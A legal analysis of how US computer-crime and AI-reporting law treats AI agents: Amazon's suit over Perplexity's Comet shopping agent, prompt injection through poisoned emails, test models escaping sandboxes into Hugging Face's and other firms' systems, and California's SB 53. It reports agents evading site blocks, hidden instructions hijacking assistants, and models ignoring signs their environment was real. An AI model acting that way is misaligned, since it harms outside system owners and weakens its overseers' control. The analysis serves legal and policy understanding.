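In the suits over prompts and stolen keys, the defendants used the computers themselves. When a customer tells an AI agent to buy something, it is less clear who is using the computer. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent shops on Amazon for its users even though Amazon forbids it. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that the customer does the accessing and the agent is only a tool. The court's reasoning also matters beyond shopping, such as when a stranger's hidden instructions take over an agent or when a model breaks into a company's systems without anyone telling it to.

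### How Comet shops

Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does. Perplexity released it in July 2025 to subscribers who paid $200 a month and made it free to everyone in October, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). It includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy products through the user's Amazon account. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps:

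1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with what the user asked for.
3. Perplexity's servers tell the Assistant what to do next on the page.
4. The Assistant does it, and the browser sends any resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers guide the Assistant through the shop, but on this description they never contact Amazon's servers themselves.

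### Amazon's notices and its block

Amazon had complained about Perplexity's agents long before it sued. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a lawyer's letter to Perplexity's chief executive, dates the dispute to November 2024, when a different Perplexity product, Buy with Pro, was placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's shop until the companies had settled on terms.

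Amazon says it noticed Comet's Assistant in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. It says Perplexity refused and, within 24 hours of Amazon blocking the Assistant, released a version of Comet that got round the block. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent the letter on 31 October and sued on 4 November.

The argument about identification concerned the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to a website to identify its software. Comet sent the same string as Chrome, so Amazon could not easily distinguish the agent from a human shopper. Amazon called this a disguise. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) replied that browsers, privacy tools and testing software leave out identifying strings every day. Under Kerr's theory, the string is also a poor barrier, because it is only a program's unverified description of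 itself. The password on the customer's account is a real barrier, but the customer had unlocked the account.

Amazon gave two main reasons for wanting the agent out. It complained in its letter that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and did not offer to add a product to an existing delivery. It also cited reports that attackers could take over the Assistant through prompt injection. Techdirt suggested a commercial motive, since Amazon designs its shop to make people buy more than they came for and an agent ignores that design.

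### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court for Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Harvard's JOLT Digest traces this distinction to *Power Ventures*, in which Facebook's letter overrode its users' consent. Chesney also found that Amazon had easily passed the CFAA's $5,000 threshold for a civil suit, because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

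The order would have barred Comet's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required Perplexity to destroy the customer data it had obtained there. Perplexity asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, but she refused. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it within days, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

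Power Ventures was an obvious precedent, because the company had also evaded a block and continued after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. But in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, McCarthy (2026) faulted Chesney for ignoring what was new, an agent that acts on a user's instructions.

### The user, with a tool

The three appeal judges struggled with the analogy at the hearing. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said the user could be seen as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

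In its decision of 4 August, written by Judge Milan Smith, the court avoided Hinderaker's question. It relied on *Van Buren* to read access as entry. Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's, because only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. The court then considered whether Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the tool's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entry by Perplexity.

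The weak point in this reasoning is the step from calling the Assistant a tool to calling it the user's tool. The court quoted a definition of "whoever" that includes companies, so Perplexity could be the one using the Assistant. The user may contribute one sentence, such as a request for toilet paper, while Perplexity's servers supply the instructions for finding and paying for it. The court evidently gave more weight to who started the task and which machine sent the requests. EFF, which had filed a brief explaining how Comet works, read the ruling to mean that supplying the Assistant's instructions is not enough control to count as access. The court did not say how much control would be enough.

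The court also had to deal with *Power Ventures*, which a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit cannot normally overrule. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court observed that the earlier decision was mainly about authorization and had assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook. The facts also differed, because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains. In that case's safe-deposit box analogy, Perplexity was like a friend who stays at home and gives the key-holder directions by telephone.

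The comparison is too favorable to Perplexity, because Perplexity also wrote the software that follows the directions. The court accepted that the Assistant was more active than the software in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a browser extension that only collected data Meta had already sent to its users. It placed Comet between the two precedents and admitted that neither matched perfectly.

The court supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied to Amazon's civil suit because the CFAA's words mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The court thought a ruling for Amazon would take the statute far from its purpose of preventing hacking. It also worried that the ruling could make users criminals for "facilitating" Perplexity's access.

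That second worry does not clearly favour Perplexity. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the court has found that the user directly meets one element of the offence, rather than being an accomplice. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against its own customers. Most of them would have a good defence, because they are allowed to enter their own accounts, and using a forbidden agent there only breaches Amazon's terms, much as Van Buren's search breached police policy. A customer who sent an agent back under another name after Amazon had closed their account would have a weaker defence.

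### The California statute

Amazon also sued under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), section 502 of the state's Penal Code. The Act covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed, and it defines access more broadly than the CFAA does. The definition, quoted in SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), includes causing input to a computer's logical or memory functions.

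The Ninth Circuit held that this claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, because the focus "is still on the person accessing or causing the access". This is less convincing than its treatment of the CFAA. Two people can cause the same event, so finding that the user accessed Amazon does not rule out that Perplexity caused the access. Perplexity's servers told the Assistant how to navigate the shop, and without them it would have done nothing. The court's answer makes sense only if "causing" means something like deciding that the access should happen, which the user did.

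The court also thought Amazon had shown little harm. Shoppers who disliked the results could blame the Assistant they had chosen, and Amazon's evidence of security risks was limited. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### What Amazon can still do

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Its opinion applies to access under the two statutes, on the evidence available early in the case, and not to tort claims. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not address whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The court also declined to decide whether other facts, or closer control by the developer, would make the developer the one who accesses a site.

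A lot therefore depends on how engineers build a product. An agent that opened Amazon's pages from a browser on its developer's servers would be harder to defend, although the shopper might notice no difference. Buy with Pro, which used accounts that Perplexity managed, seems harder to defend too. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. That may protect them from the CFAA, but it doesn't address Amazon's complaints, which would be the same whichever computer sent the request.

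Courts have sometimes held the supplier of a tool responsible as well. Goldman recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 suit against RMG. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying up scarce tickets and helped them avoid being blocked. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman suggests that the cases may be consistent if a supplier becomes responsible once it helps enough, but he thinks that rulings will be inconsistent and defences expensive because nobody can tell how much help is enough.

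A footnote says that the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through private terms for its users. Amazon can therefore forbid customers to use agents and close the accounts of those who do. A contract claim against Perplexity is harder unless Perplexity has accepted the terms, as it may have done when it opened accounts for Buy with Pro. If it hasn't, Amazon might argue that Perplexity commits the tort of interference with contract by inducing customers to break their agreements. Wilson Sonsini lists this tort, trespass to chattels and the DMCA among the theories the court left open.

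Amazon first asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The ruling depended heavily on the technical details, so Amazon could reopen the question of access if it can prove that the judges misunderstood how Comet works.

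Amazon had meanwhile blocked Meta's assistant, Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. In a message, Amazon tells shoppers that continued access by an unauthorized agent violates the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Addressing the customer fits the Ninth Circuit's view that the customer is the one visiting the shop. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

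### When a stranger directs the agent

The Perplexity ruling assumes that the agent does what its user wants, but in an indirect prompt injection the agent does what an outsider wants. Applied literally to the poisoned email, the ruling would make the mailbox's owner the person who accessed the files, since the owner is the assistant's user. The owner was entitled to open the files and did not intend to send them anywhere, and the outsider never logged in. On that reading, nobody committed the basic CFAA offence, even though the files were taken.

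*Ignore Prior Instructions*, by Thej Khanna, examines this gap in the Act's wording. The attacker plants text in their own email or web page without passing through any gate, and the agent has valid permission for each gate it passes through. The agent also cannot meet the intent requirement in paragraph (a)(2), because the law was written for people. Paragraph (a)(4), on computer fraud, has the same problem because it also requires access. Khanna would amend the definition of exceeding authorized access to cover cases where someone compels an authorized system to act outside its user's objectives.

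The amendment may be unnecessary, at least for prosecutors. Criminal law has long dealt with people who get an innocent person to do the forbidden act, such as someone who sends an unsuspecting child to carry goods out of a shop. Section 2(b) of Title 18 makes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" punishable as if they had done it, provided the act would be a federal offence "if directly performed by him or another". Opening the mailbox and copying the files directly would have been an ordinary case of access without authorization by the outsider. Under section 2(b), neither the owner's innocence nor the agent's lack of intent would matter, because the prosecutor would rely on the outsider's intent.

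The ruling for Perplexity both helps and hurts this argument. It helps because a tool with no legal personality cannot be the culprit, so a court has to look for the person behind it. It hurts because the defence would answer that Perplexity also directed an agent from a distance, and the court held that sending instructions was not entry. But Perplexity was carrying out the shopper's request to visit Amazon. The hidden instructions in the email replace the user's request with one to copy files, which the mailbox's owner never asked for and may not learn about.

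A defendant would also invoke lenity, as the Ninth Circuit did. But lenity applies only when a statute is truly ambiguous, and stealing a stranger's files is much closer to the hacking Congress had in mind than buying toilet paper is. *Morris* offers some support for liability, since the court treated the worm's author as the one who had gained access even though the worm spread from machine to machine without further direction. However, the worm broke into computers, whereas hidden text redirects a program that already has access.

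Section 2(b) helps prosecutors more than victims who sue, because it is a rule of criminal liability and a court might not read it into the CFAA's separate provision for civil suits. CDAFA may help victims more, because its own definition of the offence includes causing access. Even on the Ninth Circuit's reading, which defeated Amazon, an outsider who plants instructions so that an assistant will open someone else's files looks like "the person … causing the access".

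### Damage without access

The other route is paragraph (a)(5)(A), which does not require access. Khanna doubts that a sentence in plain English counts as "a program, information, code, or command", and adds that an agent making its own decisions comes between the outsider and the harm.

The first doubt is weak, because an email is information on any ordinary reading, and a line that tells an assistant to delete a folder is a command in the sense that matters to the victim. The second is stronger when the outsider leaves text on a web page, since the agent has to fetch it. But someone who writes text for agents to read, to make them destroy data, intends both the transmission and the result. The outsider has the same intent even if the attack fails on some agents, and the CFAA also punishes attempts.

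The main limit is what counts as damage. Khanna mentions planted instructions for agents to delete backup directories, and others to make a $5,000 payment. Deleting backups is plainly damage, but the payment fits badly because the payment system works as it should.

A prosecutor could argue that hijacking an assistant impairs the integrity of a system, whatever the assistant then does, because it no longer follows its owner's instructions. Albert and colleagues' view that corrupting a chatbot's answers to other people is probably damage supports this argument. If courts accepted it, every successful indirect injection would count as damage, including one that only steals files, even though Congress left confidentiality out of the definition. A court that had just applied lenity to the word "access" might hesitate to read "damage" so broadly. Charging an attack like EchoLeak therefore depends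 on the argument about innocent tools, but prosecutors don't need that argument to charge an attack that destroys data.

### Models that broke in during tests

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off, got out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had told them to. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that they took about 17,000 actions in less than two days. Anthropic then searched its records and disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. It had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

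These cases lack what saved Perplexity, a customer who could be said to have done the accessing, because OpenAI and Anthropic ran the models for their own purposes. If a model is a tool, its user is most naturally the company that set it to work, and that company cannot easily blame the model as an independent actor.

Lack of intent is a much better defence. The basic offence requires intentional access, and nobody at either company appears to have decided to access the systems of Hugging Face or the other organisations. Partly for this reason, Techdirt reports, there is a general consensus that the companies probably did not violate the CFAA. It adds that the intrusions caused little real damage, and quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that the Justice Department might be keener to prosecute a Chinese company for the same thing.

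Cohen and colleagues see more risk in paragraph (a)(5)(B), which applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They rightly argue that it could be reckless to give a capable model a hacking task with its safeguards off, in an environment with some link to the outside world. But the recklessness in that paragraph concerns the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Even serious carelessness about whether a model will escape does not obviously amount to intentional access.

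Their precedents have the same limitation. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a federal court in Georgia allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that had accidentally harmed a car's system. Porsche had meant to send the update to the car, so the access was deliberate. Morris had likewise released the worm to get into other people's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had tried to confine their models. The precedents would fit better if a company knew that its models could reach outside systems and ran the test anyway.

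A model's beliefs are a poor substitute for its operators' intent, and the evidence about those beliefs is disputed. Techdirt thought Anthropic's models had reasonably concluded that everything they found was part of a simulation, because their prompts described it as one. But Anthropic's own report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A court that follows the Ninth Circuit would not treat the models' recklessness as a person's intent, but it could use the finding to ask what Anthropic knew about its models' habits before the test.

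Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI for illegal access or damage. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. Such an order can make prosecution more likely, but it can't remove the CFAA's intent requirement.

### State law and the defence of autonomy

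California law lets plaintiffs avoid part of the problem. CDAFA requires a knowing act rather than an intentional one, and it covers causing access. Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, has brought a suit that relies on both laws, and California has brought its own suit against OpenAI.

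Section 1714.46 stops a company from arguing that the model, rather than the company, did it. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim, and the company can still dispute whether it could have foreseen the harm. CDAFA gives its civil remedy to owners of computers who suffer damage or loss, so Hugging Face is a more obvious plaintiff than an outside group. The "knowingly" requirement remains an obstacle if a company honestly believed that its test environment was sealed. Evidence of earlier escapes, or of warnings from its own engineers about the connection, would make that belief much harder to defend.

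## How the label decides who must be told

When a model breaks into another company's systems, or helps a user make a weapon, its developer has to work out whether to tell anyone. That may depend little on whether the act was hacking under the CFAA, because reporting laws have their own triggers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, sets such triggers for the most advanced models. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced models that deal with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). US securities law and the EU's rules on data protection, network security and AI impose separate duties, so a company that doesn't have to report to California may still have to report elsewhere.

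### What California counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have started to. A shop that rents such a model for its assistant has no duty to report under the Act. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as one of four events:

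- Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without authorization, by entering, changing or copying them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

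The second of these is the most likely to cover a jailbreak, but its threshold is very high. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

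The Act is not entirely clear about how much harm must occur before a developer has to report it. If a jailbroken model gave expert help with a chemical weapon that killed three people, the developer could argue that the risk of more than 50 casualties had not materialized, so there was nothing to report. The state could answer that the risk was real and that the three deaths resulted from it. The Act requires courts to construe it liberally in light of its purposes, which favours the state's reading, but a company reluctant to report could still rely on the wording.

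The definition excludes risks from information that anyone can find in substantially similar form, much as Microsoft declines reports about weapons content that is already public. The exclusion applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model, or a downloadable one, gives the same answer.

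### Deadlines and penalties

The developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page directs people to file through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so a cybersecurity body handles events that the Act classes as safety incidents.

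If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that discovers a jailbreak and fears that someone is about to use it to build a weapon has no duty under this rule until one of the four events has happened, though few companies would wait that long to report it.

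Failing to report carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the Act if they don't. For a developer subject to the penalty, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so embarrassment is probably the stronger incentive.

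### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

The Act had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The local news site Mission Local reported that California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The definitions explain that result. The models had clearly escaped OpenAI's control, but loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, but the harm was far below the threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties. The trigger for deception requires no injury, but leaving a test environment through a technical weakness is not necessarily deception, and the models' behaviour would also have had to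 show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the framework to "be amended to expand safeguards". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed Newsom for vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, and signing a narrower one.

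The simplest amendment would remove the words about death and injury from the trigger for loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in would then be reportable, but so might an agent that deletes the wrong folder, because the Act doesn't define "loss of control". A better amendment, based on the boundary view, would require developers to report whenever their model enters a computer belonging to someone outside the company without the owner's permission. That would cover a break-in that did no measurable damage, but not mistakes that stay inside the developer's own systems.

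SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state, but not to the organisation whose systems its model entered. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude models entered might never have found out if Anthropic had not searched its records.

### Patient records in ChatGPT

Hospitals have notified patients about much smaller events, some with no attacker or jailbreak. Tahoe Forest Health System, in Truckee, California, learned on 18 September 2026 that an employee had put identifiable patient data into ChatGPT to analyse it. According to Loading Dose AI's *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026), the data resembled an emergency department log. It included each patient's last name and first initial, record number, complaint, diagnosis, and arrival and discharge times. Tahoe Forest announced the event as a "personal health information security incident" and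 is notifying patients, though it has not said how many. It has also restricted AI platforms on its network and retrained staff.

ChatGPT apparently did what the employee asked, and nobody defeated a safeguard. The hospital still lost confidentiality, because patients' records went to an outside company. That would be true even if OpenAI never looked at or used the data.

At Johns Hopkins, the employee had also used a tool that the hospital did not permit. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*, reported that the hospital investigated and offered credit monitoring. Colon (2026), in *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*, reported that the patients had been treated at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center. The hospital notified more than 3,000 people even though the employee may have broken only a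 workplace rule about software.

After *Van Buren*, that employee might well have a good defence to a CFAA charge if the hospital had let them open the records for work, because the misuse came afterwards, as in Van Buren's case. Patients have little reason to care about that distinction, since their data has left the hospital either way. A notice to them is therefore poor evidence of hacking.

Notice does not require bad intent either. On 25 May, someone working on an approved research study at Loma Linda University Health "inadvertently uploaded" a patient file to an outside AI platform (Loma Linda University Health, 2026). The file may have included record numbers, dates of birth and some information about orthopaedic care, but no Social Security numbers or financial details. The hospital asked the platform to delete the data and posted its notice on 27 July, nine weeks after the upload.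 SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but the Act would not have covered this one.

These cases depend on whose information went where, which is close to the boundary view. But that view has a weakness as a guide to blame, because the person who crossed the hospital's boundary was an employee trying to get work done, and the model's developer had no obvious way of knowing that it should not have received the data.

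### The six test cases

SB 53 and the hospital notices give very different results for the six test cases. The results in the table's last column are inferences from what Tahoe Forest, Johns Hopkins and Loma Linda did, on the assumption that any exposed data came from a hospital.

| Test case | Report to California under SB 53 | Notice to patients |
|---|---|---|
| The coaxed chatbot | no, unless expert help with a weapon ends in catastrophe | no |
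| The false professional | no, with the same exception | no |
| The extracted system prompt | no | no, unless the prompt contains patient data |
| The poisoned email | no, unless one attack does catastrophic harm | likely, if the files identify patients |
| The stolen keys | no, unless the thief's use of the model ends in catastrophe | only if the key also exposes stored records |
| The break-in | no, unless the harm is catastrophic and people barely supervised the model | likely, if the intruder reaches patient records |

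In the cases of the coaxed chatbot and the false professional, the developer's duty to report under SB 53 does not depend on how the user got the answer. If a model gives expert help with a biological weapon and the weapon causes mass casualties, the developer must report it whether the user jailbroke the model, lied about being a scientist or simply asked. The Act therefore does not need to define a jailbreak, and developers do not have to settle whether one happened, which was the dispute over Fable 5. This fits the view that the developer has a safety failure to deal with, whatever the user did.

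The Act protects model weights, which it defines as numerical parameters that training adjusts, so a system prompt, which is text that a developer writes, does not count. A shop might lose a valuable trade secret if a customer extracts its prompt, but extraction is not among the kinds of conduct that make a risk catastrophic. Distillation also falls outside the trigger for stolen weights, because the rival copies answers without accessing the weights.

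The poisoned email fits the Act's wording better than an ordinary jailbreak does. The assistant obeys an outsider, so the mailbox owner could say it has evaded "the control of its … user". Sending off private files might also count as theft if a person did it. The event is too small to meet the threshold, but a hidden instruction that made thousands of companies' assistants move money could pass $1 billion, although the developer might dispute whether thousands of thefts were a "single incident".

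In the stolen-key case, the thief can use the model but does not get its weights. The customer whose money the thief spends would want to know, but SB 53 does not require the developer to tell customers anything.

A cyberattack counts towards a catastrophic risk only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the espionage campaign run through Claude Code, people made a few important decisions in each operation. If a similar campaign caused billions of dollars in damage, the developer could argue that those decisions were meaningful supervision and that it didn't have to report the attack. That argument would be stronger if the criminals managed the attack more closely. The condition makes sense if the law is mainly about machines that act on their own, but a person's approval of each stage does not reduce the harm to the companies under attack.

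More than one duty can apply to the same break-in. If an unsupervised agent shut down a hospital network, injured more than 50 patients and copied their records, the developer would have to send California a report about the model, and the hospital would presumably notify its patients about their data.

### A dangerous jailbreak that has hurt nobody

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological weapons from a leading model. This may be the most worrying way a safeguard can fail, but none of SB 53's four events has occurred, so the developer does not have to report it. One of the Act's triggers can apply before anyone is hurt, but it covers a model deceiving its developer, and in a jailbreak a user manipulates the model.

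Other parts of the Act might make such a jailbreak public. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators before or when it releases a new frontier model. A jailbreak found before the launch could affect those results. If the tester finds it a week after the launch, the developer need not publish anything more until it releases another model or substantially modifies this one.

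Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could cover a model's escape during testing, even one too minor to be a critical safety incident, but would not cover a customer's jailbreak of a released product.

A developer may keep quiet about a jailbreak, but it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A company that knew of an unrepaired universal jailbreak would likely break this rule if it announced that nobody could get weapons advice from its model. The Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it would probably excuse the same announcement if the company made it before learning of the jailbreak.

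The Act can also make a company's own promises binding. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company promised in its framework to tell the state about every universal jailbreak for biological weapons, breaking that promise could bring the same penalty as failing to report an incident, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

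An employee might be protected for reporting a jailbreak that their company had lawfully kept to itself. A frontier developer may not forbid or punish disclosures by staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority even if nobody has been hurt.

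The Act gives outside researchers much less. Members of the public can use the state's reporting system, but only for critical safety incidents, and the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review the public's. The researcher who complained that Anthropic had not answered an email about a working jailbreak would have no clear way to report it to the state.

### Whether developers should have to report more

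The main argument for a wider duty is that other people could learn from one developer's failure before it harms anyone. A company that hears about a universal jailbreak can test its own models for the same weakness. Companies share some information voluntarily, as Anthropic does with evidence of distillation. SB 53 also encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. But the California Legislature found that voluntary publication had not been consistent or sufficient across the industry.

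Developers can learn little from each other's SB 53 reports, because the reports are confidential and exempt from California's public-records law. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or suitable state agencies, but other AI companies are not on that list. The office must produce an annual report with anonymized totals from January 2027, so California has not yet had to publish any figures on filings. If it has received only one or two reports, engineers will learn very little from a total with the details removed.

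Sharing the details of a working jailbreak can help engineers block it, but it can also help other people use it. The Legislature justified the secrecy on the ground that incident reports may contain information that could threaten public safety. The Act requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Officials could therefore learn that a dangerous jailbreak exists without receiving the prompt. Another developer would need the prompt, or at least the method, to fix the problem, so leaving those details out makes a report safer to circulate but less useful for repairs.

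The disclosure process for ordinary software flaws is only a partial model for jailbreaks. Once a supplier has repaired a flaw, publishing its details in the CVE catalogue is less dangerous, but publishing a jailbreak method may never be clearly safe. Confidential sharing among developers seems more practical, although the companies would have to trust competitors with evidence of their own weaknesses.

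A wider duty could also send officials more trivial reports than they could use. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, too many for an emergency services office to read a report on each. That is a reason not to require a report for every usage policy violation, but a duty limited to universal jailbreaks for weapons would produce far fewer reports. Anthropic's paid testers found only a handful of these jailbreaks. The hard part would be deciding which jailbreaks qualify, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed.

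Having to report jailbreaks might also discourage companies from looking for them. The companies that test their models most thoroughly would find and report the most jailbreaks, and published totals could make them look the least safe. SB 53 avoids this problem for deceptive models by exempting behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. The same exemption for jailbreaks would exclude most of the useful findings, because testers are often the first to discover them.

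A better rule might give developers time to fix a jailbreak before they have to report it. For example, a company might have to tell the state about a universal jailbreak for weapons only if it still worked 15 days after the company learned of it. A company that found a jailbreak through thorough testing and fixed it quickly would then have no report to file, but the state would learn of one that stayed open for months. Officials would need to test whether the fix blocked more than the exact wording in the original report, or a company could meet the deadline by blocking one sentence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's decisions about how to apply SB 53 could influence other governments. A workable rule for jailbreaks there might therefore spread.

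## How the label decides who pays and who may test

A provider may be able to make a user pay for its engineers' time if a court treats the user's jailbreak as hacking. If the court instead treats the jailbreak as a product defect, an injured user or their family may be able to recover damages from the provider. Researchers who bypass safeguards to test how well they work have a stake in both questions.

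### What a provider can claim from a user

Pfefferkorn (2022) explains in *Shooting the Messenger* that people who sue under the CFAA usually rely on having lost at least $5,000 within a year. The Act defines loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim", including the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system. Staff time counts, so 50 hours of work at $100 an hour is enough, and courts tend to accept the victim's own figures.

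In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court remarked that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files. That could have made it much harder to sue over a jailbreak, which corrupts nothing. But Van Buren was appealing a criminal conviction, so the Court did not need to decide what counts as loss in a civil suit, and lower courts do not have to follow the remark. Pfefferkorn reviewed their decisions up to late 2022 and found that most had not changed their approach. Courts in the Second and Ninth Circuits, which already read "loss" narrowly, sometimes cited the remark to support that reading. Courts in the Eleventh Circuit continued to count the direct costs of responding to a violation. A federal judge in Utah expressly refused to limit loss to technological harm.

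Even courts that read the word narrowly may count the cost of an investigation. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a California judge declined to exclude investigative costs, but doubted that a company could count the cost of investigating something that turned out not to violate the Act. In the airline Ryanair's dispute with the travel company Booking, a Delaware court accepted Ryanair's claim that it had spent more than $5,000 to "find, diagnose, and block access" to its website. An AI company that spends two weeks tracing a jailbreak could cite both decisions. It would still have to prove that the jailbreak violated the Act, because meeting the $5,000 threshold only allows it to sue.

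### One jailbreak, priced two ways

Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month finds a universal jailbreak, tries it on a few forbidden questions and emails the method to the provider. Computing the answers costs the provider $3. Its staff, at $100 an hour, spend 30 hours checking what the subscriber obtained and 80 hours changing and testing the filter.

| Cost to the provider | Amount | Contract damages | CFAA loss, if a computer must be harmed | CFAA loss, if all response costs count |
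|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the answers | $3 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Checking what the subscriber obtained | $3,000 | $0 to $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
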